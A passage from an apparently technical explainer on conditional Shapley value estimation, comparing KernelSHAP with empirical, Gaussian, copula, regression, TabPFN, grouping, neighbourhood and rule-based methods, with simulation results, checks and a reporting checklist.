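The average fill-in weight is 97 kg, compared with 73 kg in KernelSHAP. The estimator still runs the model on hybrid points, but the implausible ones barely affect the estimate.

### From a narrow bandwidth back to KernelSHAP

As the bandwidth grows, the exponent in the weight formula approaches zero for every row, so every weight approaches 1 and the weighted average approaches KernelSHAP's plain average. Ordinary KernelSHAP is therefore the empirical estimator with an infinite bandwidth.

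Suppose two normal features have a correlation of 0.9, x₁ = 2 is known, and the training set has 2,000 rows. The correct average for x₂ is 1.8, but in a large sample the estimator gives 1.8/(1 + σ²). The last column below shows how many equally weighted rows would give an equally noisy average.

| Bandwidth σ | Average fill-in for x₂ | Effective number of rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.78 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 289 |
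| 1 | 0.90 | 889 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1,715 |
| infinite (KernelSHAP) | 0 | 2,000 |

A narrow bandwidth gives nearly the right average but relies on few rows, so the estimate is noisy. Widening it reduces the noise but moves the estimate back toward the one obtained by assuming independence.

Aas and colleagues chose the bandwidth σ with a corrected version of the AIC, the criterion that some KernelSHAP software uses to select features. Doing this for every coalition and every explained instance takes a lot of computation, so they also tried sharing one bandwidth among coalitions of the same size, and fixing it at 0.1. The shared bandwidth worked about as well as the full search.

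The empirical estimator gets worse as more features become known, because fewer rows are similar to the explained instance on all of them. For example, suppose a dataset has 2,000 rows of independent normal features, and the explained instance is average on every feature. About 766 rows lie within half a standard deviation of it on one feature, 112 on all of three features, and 16 on all of five. For nine features, the expected number is less than one.

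The combined method therefore uses similar rows for coalitions of up to three features, and the normal distribution or the copula for larger ones. With the bandwidth fixed, it takes about as long as ordinary KernelSHAP.

### Tests against known conditional values

Aas and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated data, for which they could calculate the conditional values from the true distribution. They ran each experiment on ten training sets of 2,000 rows and explained 100 new cases for each set. Because the data had at most ten features, they could evaluate every coalition.

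The experiments with three features used normal data, skewed data and data in two clusters, each with both a linear model and a model built from step functions. The earlier result, that the original KernelSHAP performs worse than the replacements once the correlation exceeds 0.05, comes from the linear model with normal data. No single replacement was best in every experiment. Fitting a normal distribution generally worked best for normal data, while weighting similar rows worked best for the clusters, where a single normal distribution puts many fill-in values in the empty space between them.

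One of the experiments with ten features used skewed data and a model made of boosted decision trees. It also included TreeSHAP, a related algorithm for tree-based models that uses the structure of the trees to account for some of the dependence. The mean absolute errors of the attributions were:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Original KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
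| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Similar rows, bandwidth 0.1 | 0.307 |
| Similar rows, then copula | 0.236 |
| Similar rows, then normal distribution | 0.199 |

The best combination had about a sixth of the original's error, while TreeSHAP was practically no better than the original. The normal distribution did better than the copula, even though the data were skewed and the copula is meant for such data.

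As in the linear test, this experiment measures error against conditional Shapley values, so most of KernelSHAP's error of 1.182 comes from the difference between marginal and conditional values. Measured against marginal values, KernelSHAP's error would have been close to zero, and the best combination's error would have been at least about 0.98. The experiment is good evidence that the new estimators come close to conditional values.

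### Predicting the model's output from fewer features

Conditional values can also be estimated without any fill-in values. Because the conditional expectation has the smallest average squared error of any guess based on the known features, an ordinary regression can learn it:

1. Run the model on every training row and record its output.
2. Delete the columns for the absent features.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the recorded output from the remaining columns.
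4. Enter the known values of x\* into this regression to get v(S).

For f = x₁ and a correlation of 0.9, regressing the output on x₂ gives a slope of about 0.9. At x₂ = 3 the estimate is 2.7, which matches the conditional value from the previous section. The original model runs only on real rows, so this approach uses no hybrid points.

*Separate regression* fits a new regression for each coalition, which means 254 regressions for eight features and 16,382 for fourteen. *Surrogate regression* fits one regression for all coalitions. Its inputs are the known feature values, zeros for the absent ones, and a mask marking which features are absent. Because each training row appears once for every coalition, 1,000 rows with 16 features become about 65.5 million rows.

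*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares both kinds of regression with the independence assumption, two generative methods and the estimators of Aas and colleagues. Generative methods learn to produce realistic fill-in values without assuming a particular distribution. One, ctree, grows a decision tree for each coalition and draws fill-in values from the training rows in the same leaf as x\*. The other, VAEAC, trains a single neural network to reconstruct hidden features for all coalitions.

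The main simulations used eight normal features, 1,000 training rows and 250 explained cases. Methods that assumed a normal or similar distribution were usually the most accurate, as expected when that assumption is correct. Among the other methods, generative ones did best with weak to moderate dependence, and separate regressions became similarly accurate as dependence grew. The independence assumption worked well for independent features but was often the worst choice when dependence was strong.

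When Olsen and colleagues switched to skewed features with nonlinear dependence, the normal estimator became less accurate, and VAEAC was generally second only to a method that assumed the correct distribution. With only 100 training rows, the independence assumption did relatively better because the other methods had too little data to learn from. The comparison somewhat favours the regressions because Olsen and colleagues tuned settings only for those methods.

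They also found that a regression works best when it resembles the model being explained, for example when a smooth regression is used for a smooth model or a tree-based regression for a tree-based model.

Computing time depends on how many predictions need explaining. For 250 cases, 254 coalitions and 250 fill-in draws, methods that use fill-in values need up to about 16 million model runs. In one simulation with a slow model, the normal estimator took 37 minutes of processor time to explain all 250 cases, or about 9 seconds each. Projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth curves of weighted sums of the features, took about 100 seconds to train and then explained all 250 cases in under a second. It was faster overall when explaining more than about a dozen predictions.

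### Scoring estimates on real data

The true conditional values are unknown for real data. Olsen and colleagues used a score proposed by Frye and colleagues, which averages the squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated v(S) over coalitions and test cases. For each coalition, this difference splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-\hat v)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-v)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v-\hat v)^2\bigr].$$

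The term with f − v is the same for every method, so a lower score means the estimate is closer to the conditional value. For f = x₁ with only x₂ known and a correlation of 0.9, a perfect estimator scores 0.19. The marginal value, which is always 0, scores 1. The gap of 0.81 is the average squared difference between the marginal and conditional values.

The lowest possible score is unknown for real data, so the score can rank methods but cannot show how close the best one is to the truth. It also measures errors in v(S), which may partly cancel in the attributions. Still, in Olsen and colleagues' simulations, methods with low scores tended to have accurate attributions.

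The table shows results for four datasets. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Independence | Gaussian copula | VAEAC | Best separate regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, seven features | 8.7 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Diabetes | 0.20 | 0.127 | 0.128 | 0.126 |
| Red wine | 0.145 | 0.107 | 0.093 | 0.071 |
| Census income | 0.041 | – | 0.027 | 0.026 |

The independence assumption does worst by far on the abalone data, which describe the size and weight of shellfish and have an average correlation of 0.89 between features. It is also clearly worse on the census data, where the numerical features have an average correlation of only 0.06. Most of the census features are categories, such as marital status and family relationship, which can depend strongly on each other without affecting that figure. Low correlations among the numerical features alone therefore don't justify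 using KernelSHAP as a substitute for conditional values.

The best method can take a lot of computation. The separate regressions for the census data took 35 days of processor time, compared with about five and a half days for VAEAC. Surrogate regressions on the full set of rows ran out of memory, because 30,000 people and 14 features produce 491 million rows.

### The shapr package

The R package shapr, which Jullum and colleagues describe, includes all of these families, and its companion shaprpy makes them available in Python. Users supply a model, the cases to explain, the training data, a baseline prediction and the name of an estimator. When all features are categorical, the package can also calculate conditional probabilities directly from how often each combination occurs. shapr includes the independence assumption for reference, but Jullum and colleagues advise against using it.

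The package reports the score described above, so users can try several estimators and keep the one with the lowest score. It also reports a standard deviation for each attribution, but this measures only the error from sampling coalitions. If someone fits a normal distribution to data that form two clusters and evaluates every coalition, no sampling error remains, but every v(S) may still be wrong.

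When shapr adds coalitions step by step, it follows Covert and Lee's stopping rule, except that it stops once the median ratio over all explained cases is below the threshold. Up to half of the cases can still have ratios above it, so it is worth checking the standard deviations for any case of particular interest.

### A pretrained model for tables

Separate regression was too slow for most neural networks because each coalition needed its own training run. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets, avoids these runs. A user gives it training rows, their outcomes and new rows together, and it predicts the outcomes for the new rows.

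Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN as the regression model for each coalition, predicting the explained model's outputs from the known features. They reused the datasets and models from the earlier comparison. The table compares the best earlier method with the best TabPFN version that uses separate regression.

| Dataset | Best earlier score | Time | TabPFN score | Time |
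|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, seven features | 1.169 | 2 minutes | 1.135 | 2 minutes |
| Abalone, eight features | 1.180 | 12 hours | 1.142 | 4 minutes |
| Diabetes | 0.126 | 2 seconds | 0.125 | 12 minutes |
| Red wine | 0.071 | 9 hours | 0.129 | 29 minutes |
| Census income | 0.026 | 35 days | 0.029 | 11 hours |

TabPFN ran on a GPU and the earlier methods on CPUs, so their times are only roughly comparable. The reduction from 12 hours to 4 minutes also depends on which earlier method is used for comparison. Projection pursuit regression had already almost matched the 12-hour result on the same data, scoring 1.185 in under 4 minutes on a laptop.

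Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only slightly worse than tree-based regressions when the explained model is not smooth. This is fair for the census data but not for the wine data, where the explained model is a random forest. On the wine data, TabPFN's best score was closer to the independence assumption's 0.145 than to the 0.071 of separate random forests.

By default, TabPFN averages eight slightly different predictions. In a simulation, using a single prediction reduced the total running time from 210 to 64 seconds with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

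TabPFN did less well as a single surrogate for all coalitions. Marking the absent features as missing gave poor results, probably because TabPFN's artificial training data rarely had whole columns missing. Adding examples with missing columns helped, but the version tested is limited to 50,000 rows. That leaves about 197 rows per coalition with eight features and three with fourteen.

### Confidence intervals for average importance

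Even when an estimator scores well, users may not know how far to trust a particular number. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides confidence intervals for a feature's conditional importance across all cases, but not for its attribution in one prediction. Importance here means how much knowing the feature reduces the average squared difference between f(x) and v(S), averaged over coalitions with the usual Shapley weights.

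The model f = 2x₁ + x₃ ignores x₂, but x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁, and x₃ is independent of both. On its own, x₂ accounts for 4 × 0.8² = 2.56 of the variance in the output. Once x₁ is known, x₂ accounts for 0 additional variance. The conditional importance of x₂ is the average of these two values, 1.28, while its marginal importance is 0.

The method divides the data into three parts. For each part, it fits a Gaussian copula to the other two and calculates every row's contribution to the importance. The estimate is the average of these contributions, and their spread determines the width of the interval.

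Squaring the difference between f(x) and an average of a few random fill-ins would bias the result upward, because noise in the average increases the squared difference. Gnasso avoids this by splitting the fill-ins into two independent batches, calculating the difference from each batch, and multiplying the two differences.

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. With 500 rows of independent normal features, the intervals did so in 91% to 96% of repetitions, depending on the feature. In a second simulation, x₁ and x₂ had increasing correlations:

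| Correlation | Coverage for x₁ | Coverage for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

With only 60 repetitions per row, differences of a few percentage points may be chance, but the drop at 0.9 is much too large to be chance. The intervals become too narrow when features are nearly interchangeable, and Gnasso found that more data did not fix this. The intervals therefore work worst under strong dependence, where marginal and conditional importance can differ most.

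The intervals also assume that the copula describes the data well. In another test, x₁ and x₂ were more closely related at low values than at high ones, which a Gaussian copula cannot represent. Coverage fell to 80% for x₁ and 88% for x₂.

Intervals for a single prediction are harder to obtain than intervals for an average over all cases, because the information about the conditional values at x\* comes mainly from the rows near x\* rather than from every row. Gnasso notes that an analysis of a single prediction would have to concentrate on those rows, which makes the intervals less reliable in small samples.

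### Why outlying instances remain hard

An outlying instance has few rows near it by definition. Return to the two features with a correlation of 0.9, 2,000 training rows and a bandwidth of 0.1, with only x₁ known:

| Known value of x₁ | Effective number of rows | Typical error in the average fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 281 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 172 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 39 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.24 |

At x₁ = 3, the estimate depends on about three rows, so it is noisy. Widening the bandwidth to about 0.46 would give as many effective rows as at x₁ = 2, but it would also lower the average fill-in from 2.7 to 2.2, so a user can reduce the noise only by moving the estimate back towards KernelSHAP's.

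The shortage gets worse as more features become known. For an average instance with independent features, about 112 of 2,000 rows were within half a standard deviation of the instance on three features. For an instance two standard deviations above average on all three, the expected number is less than one. Olsen and colleagues also note that conditioning on many features leaves few similar rows, but including less similar ones breaks the dependence between features.

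Instances that break the correlation may have no close neighbours in the data. Suppose the model has a third feature, x₃, and we know that x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2. The nearest of 2,000 rows will typically be at a scaled distance of about 4. With a bandwidth of 0.1, a row at distance 4.1 gets practically no weight compared with one at 4.0, so the estimator takes its value for x₃ almost entirely from the nearest row, even though that row is very different from the explained instance.

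The normal distribution's formulas give an estimate at any distance from the data. But far from the centre, that estimate depends on the assumption that the relation seen among ordinary cases still holds.

Suppose 99% of cases follow the usual distribution, with a correlation of 0.9. The other 1% come from a group in which x₁ and x₂ are independent and have three times the standard deviation. A normal distribution fitted to all the data works well for ordinary cases. At x₁ = 1, it gives an average x₂ of 0.83, close to the correct value of 0.90. At x₁ = 4, it gives 3.3, but the correct value is 0.7, because about 80% of the cases there belong to the small group.

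The copula also cannot distinguish a feature value just above the largest training value from one far above it, because it uses only the value's rank among the training data.

Regressions have to extrapolate too. Suppose f = x₁, and a regression has to predict the output at x₂ = 5, which is larger than any x₂ in the training data. A linear regression continues its line and predicts about 4.5. A random forest predicts roughly what it would at the largest x₂ it was trained on, about 3. We can't tell from the training data which is right. Separate regression avoids running the original model in regions without training data, but the new regression may be just as unreliable in those regions.

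The scores and simulation errors above are averages over test cases, most of which are ordinary, so a low average is weak evidence that an estimator is accurate for outlying ones. In the example with the small group, only about one case in 700 has an x₁ above 3.5, so an estimator could be badly wrong for all of them and still have one of the lowest scores.

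## Grouping features, narrowing the background and checking the result

Three other fixes avoid estimating a conditional distribution for every coalition. One assigns Shapley values to groups of related features, another draws fill-in values from rows near the instance being explained, and the third rules out combinations of feature values known to be impossible.

### Three ways to explain a group

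If height and weight form a group, the simplest way to get the group's attribution is to compute an attribution for each feature and add the two.

In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) treat each group of features as a single player, so that its features become known together. They then apply the ordinary Shapley formula to groups instead of individual features.

Owen values, which date from 1977, give each feature its own attribution but account for the groups. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes them as Shapley values averaged only over feature orders in which each group's members appear consecutively. According to its documentation, the shap library produces Owen values when the features are clustered into a hierarchy.

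*Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) distinguishes the same three approaches and notes that adding up finished values ignores the groups during the calculation. That matters for the hybrid points. A coalition that contains height but not weight splits the pair, and only such coalitions can produce the two-metre person who weighs 48 kg. For ten features in five pairs, the numbers are:

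| Method | Coalitions used | Coalitions that split a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up Shapley values | 1,024 | 992 |
| Owen values | 192 | 160 |
| Each pair as one player | 32 | 0 |

Summing the Shapley values of the features in each group avoids no implausible points. Owen values avoid many, because they split at most one group at a time. Treating each group as one player avoids all points that break a relation within a group, but not those that break one between groups.

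A variant of model B from the section on outlying instances shows the effect. Let x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and let x₃ be independent of both. The model returns x₁, plus 5 if x₁ is above 2, x₂ is below 0 and x₃ is above 0. Real cases practically never meet the first two conditions together. At (3, 3, 1), the marginal attributions are:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Pair | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
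| Adding up Shapley values | 3.83 | −1.04 | 2.79 | 0.21 |
| Owen values | 3.94 | −0.94 | 3 | 0 |
| Pair as one player | – | – | 3 | 0 |

Adding up individual attributions gives x₃ some credit for an effect that occurs only at hybrid points, while the other two methods give it none. But Owen values still use the coalition in which x₁ is known and x₂ is not, so the attributions to x₁ and x₂ remain distorted.

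The totals differ here because the extra 5 depends on three features at once. If a model has no interactions among three or more features, adding up marginal values gives the same group totals as treating groups as players, because both methods then split an interaction between two groups in half. For the original model B, the attributions of 4.25 and −1.25 add up to 3, so the distortion cancels.

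The two methods need stronger conditions to agree on conditional values. Jullum and colleagues prove that they agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which independence alone is not enough. The model is f = x₂x₃, with groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₃}. With the same correlation as above, at (2, 1, 1), adding up the features' conditional values gives the groups 0.2 and 0.8, while treating the groups as players gives them 0.5 each.

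In simulations with ten normally distributed features, Jullum and colleagues found that the gap between the two methods grew with the correlation between groups for a linear model. They also report a large gap for a nonlinear model with independent features. That model contains only interactions between two features, so the two methods' exact values must agree. This gap probably comes from noise in the 1,000 random draws used to estimate each expectation.

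### Choosing the groups

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by meaning or by statistical dependence. They say there is no gold standard and that trying several groupings can be informative. In a car insurance example, they sorted 23 features into three groups, covering personal information, driving record and car information. For a 37-year-old father with ten penalty points and a previously revoked licence, the driving record strongly raised the predicted chance of a claim. This explanation is easy to read, but it does not show how much the points and the revoked licence each contributed.

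Many models store a category such as occupation as a set of yes-or-no columns, one for each occupation, and these columns form a natural group. If KernelSHAP treats them as separate features, it can create a person with two occupations or none. Treating the whole group as one player prevents this.

Grouping also reduces computation. With 50 features in five groups, the Shapley formula has 16 terms for each group, instead of about 563 trillion for each feature.

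Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups are independent of one another, their marginal and conditional values are the same. The choice between the two definitions then matters only for the individual features inside the groups.

They also tested whether grouping makes explanations more stable. They generated data in which the outcome was 3x₂x₃ plus noise and x₁ was almost a copy of x₂, then trained five models on versions of the data with slightly different amounts of noise in the features. All five made nearly the same predictions as the true formula, but in the worst case the attribution of x₁ typically differed by 0.67. When x₁ and x₂ were treated as one player, the difference for that model was 0.04. Simply adding the separate attributions of x₁ and x₂ would probably give much of this improvement, because credit that moves from x₂ to x₁ stays within the pair.

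### Groups of features in a mortgage study

Aas and colleagues used both grouping and conditional values in a study of mortgage default. Their 28 features, such as the average balance of a savings account or the largest number of transactions in a day, summarised a year of daily bank records. They trained a model of 50 boosted trees on 12,696 cases and compared KernelSHAP with their combined method from the previous section.

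The two methods gave very similar values for two features that were almost independent of all the others, but very different values for the highest checking-account balance and one other feature, both of which depended strongly on other features.

Aas and colleagues grouped the features using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is the share of pairs of cases that two features rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. The distance between two features was 1 − |τ|, so strongly related features were close together whether the relation was positive or negative. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the two closest groups, measuring the distance between groups by the least related pair of features, one from each group. This produced twelve groups.

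Kendall's τ, like ordinary correlation, is zero for the sine and cosine of a random angle, so this procedure would not group them. Miroshnikov and colleagues use a measure based on mutual information, which can also detect relationships that neither rise nor fall steadily.

Aas and colleagues computed a Shapley value for each feature, added up the values within each group, and showed the results for two people. The methods ranked the groups very differently for both people. For one of them, group 12 raised the predicted probability of default the most according to the combined method, but lowered it the most according to KernelSHAP.

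Aas and colleagues trust their own result more, but KernelSHAP's could be accurate under the marginal definition. Either way, the choice of definition can reverse the sign of a whole group's contribution, so it still matters after the contributions of related features are added up. Two people are too few to show how often this happens.

### Drawing fill-in values from nearby rows

Neighbourhood SHAP, which Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed, keeps the marginal fill-in but gives more weight to background rows near x\*. The weight of a row is

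$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where D is the distance between the row and x\* on the absent features, and σ is the bandwidth. The empirical estimator from the previous section measures distance on the known features instead. It looks for rows that match what is known, whereas Neighbourhood SHAP looks for fill-in values close to those of x\* itself.

This changes the baseline. When every feature is absent, v(S) is now an average over cases similar to x\*, not over everyone. For f = x₁ + x₂ at (3, 3), with our usual correlation of 0.9 and ordinary straight-line distance, the results in a large sample are:

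| Bandwidth σ | Average fill-in for x₂ when x₁ = 3 is known | Baseline | Total to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 5.63 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.92 | 3.08 |
| infinite (KernelSHAP) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

With a bandwidth σ of 0.5, the average filled-in value is close to the 2.7 expected among real cases. But most of the prediction has moved into the baseline, so the attributions explain only how this case differs from similar ones. As σ approaches zero, all the attributions approach zero.

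Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested how realistic the hybrid points were by training classifiers to tell them apart from real rows. On four datasets, the classifiers did significantly worse when the bandwidth was small. Neighbourhood SHAP was also less easily deceived by a model designed to fool KernelSHAP. The model predicted reoffending from race alone when an input looked real, and from an unrelated column when it looked like a hybrid point. For ten people, Neighbourhood SHAP attributed a larger share of the prediction to race than KernelSHAP did, and none to the unrelated column.

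For one hot day in bicycle rental data, the attribution of temperature was positive with KernelSHAP but negative with a small bandwidth. The correlation between temperature and rentals was 0.47 over all days but −0.08 among days with nearly the same temperature as that one. Both signs can be correct, since a hot day may have more rentals than an average day but fewer than a slightly cooler one. However, the correlation of −0.08 only weakly supports the negative sign.

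Staying near x\* means staying near the data only if x\* is an ordinary case. At (2, −2), with x₁ known and a bandwidth of 0.5, the average fill-in for x₂ is −1.78, while the average x₂ among real cases with x₁ = 2 is 1.8. Almost every hybrid point is then as implausible as the instance itself. Few rows lie near such an instance, so the baseline is also noisy.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths. This takes no extra model runs, because only the weights change. They also suggest keeping the bandwidth wide enough that the nearest 25% of rows have no more than 75% of the total weight.

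### Ruling out impossible combinations

Some features are related by exact rules. For instance, if a lender defines life stages by age, a person's age determines their life stage. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses such rules to restrict the fill-in values. The rules come from the structure of a database, the query that produced the table, or the data.

In the RelShap example, a 35-year-old applicant is refused a loan. When age is known and life stage is absent, KernelSHAP may fill in "older" from another applicant's row, whereas RelShap fills in "middle", the only life stage that fits the applicant's age. The coalition {age} therefore always has the same value as {age, life stage}, so the model needs to run for only one of them. With these rules, the attribution of life stage fell from 0.23 to zero.

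Lee and colleagues then tested a model that predicts 1 for anyone over 50 and 0 for everyone else, but returns arbitrary extra amounts when age and life stage contradict each other. They measured how many coalitions led to such contradictions:

| Method | Coalitions that break the rule |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap, which stays within an estimated region of real data | 5.1% |
| Estimated conditional values | 4.8% |
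| RelShap | 0% |

As the extra amounts grew, KernelSHAP increasingly ranked life stage above age. RelShap always gave age the larger attribution.

The zero in the table is convincing, but the ranking is harder to interpret. When only life stage is known, RelShap's definition allows only ages that belong to that stage, so with just these two features its value equals the exact conditional value. A 63-year-old's life stage implies that the person is over 50, so age and life stage should tie by this definition. A consistent lead for age must come from how the software handles this case.

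Across nine datasets, an average of 64% to 74% of coalitions broke at least one rule under the standard methods, even with the most basic set of rules. Enforcing those rules typically replaced about one of the three most important features.

By default, RelShap enforces only exact rules. Height does not determine weight, so the two-metre person who weighs 48 kg remains possible unless the user combines RelShap with a conditional estimator. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that false rules are another risk. If every age occurs only once in a small table, age appears to determine every other feature. An optional mode that traces rows back to the original database has a similar problem. Only one applicant in the example is 35, so knowing the age reveals that applicant's job and total spending.

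### Checking an explanation

None of these repairs suits every case, so it helps to check what an explanation depends on before relying on it. The trained model should stay fixed throughout the check. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* points out that retraining can change attributions because the new model really behaves differently.

1. **Rerun with new seeds.** Use the same background rows and turn off the penalty. Any differences are sampling error, which more coalitions will reduce. Agreement between runs does not rule out a problem with the hybrid points.
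2. **Change the background.** Draw several random samples of the same size from the same population. If the attributions vary, use more rows.
3. **Measure how far the hybrid points lie from real rows.** Put the features on a common scale and find the distance from each hybrid point to the nearest training row. Do the same for real rows that were not used in training. If many hybrid points are farther away than 99% of those real rows, the explanation relies on regions with little data.
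4. **Compare marginal and conditional values.** The R package shapr computes both. If they differ, try a second conditional estimator to see whether the difference is an estimation error.

A classifier can replace the distances in the third step, as in the test by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues. It should be trained on hybrid points made from many explained instances, because with only one it may just learn to recognise that instance's values. Neither check measures how much the implausible points affect the attributions. One way to test this is to recompute the attributions without the farthest points and compare them with the originals. A large change does not prove that the model's outputs at those points are wrong, since removing them also shifts the average fill-in value.

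When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that they explain the same output and use the same features. They then compare the value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. If all of these match, the methods really do disagree. A difference between marginal and conditional Shapley values doesn't count as a real disagreement in this sense, because the two use different value functions.

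### What to report

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. For KernelSHAP, the items could be filled in as follows:

| Item | What to state for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The model, its training data, and whether the output is a probability or log odds |
| Features | Any groups, and any scaling or rounding in the charts |
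| Baseline | The source and number of background rows, and whether k-means summarised them |
| Value function | Marginal or conditional, with the estimator if conditional |
| Coalition strategy | How the software chose coalitions, and how many it evaluated |
| Properties | Which of the Shapley properties hold for the reported numbers |
| Approximation | Seeds, standard errors, and the penalty setting |
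| Sanity check | Whether attributions change when the model's parameters or training labels are randomised |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each |
| Known problems | Dependent features, and the results of the checks above |

The checklist does not mention a penalty, but KernelSHAP users should report the l1_reg setting and the software version so that readers know whether the lasso could have set an attribution to zero.

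In their example for a credit-risk model, Sarpong and Commey note that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. This is more useful than a general warning about correlated features because readers learn which attributions to treat with caution.

Faithfulness measures need care when features are dependent. Many of them replace the most important features with other values and record how much the prediction changes. This also creates implausible inputs, so an explanation can score well because it describes the model's behaviour away from the data.
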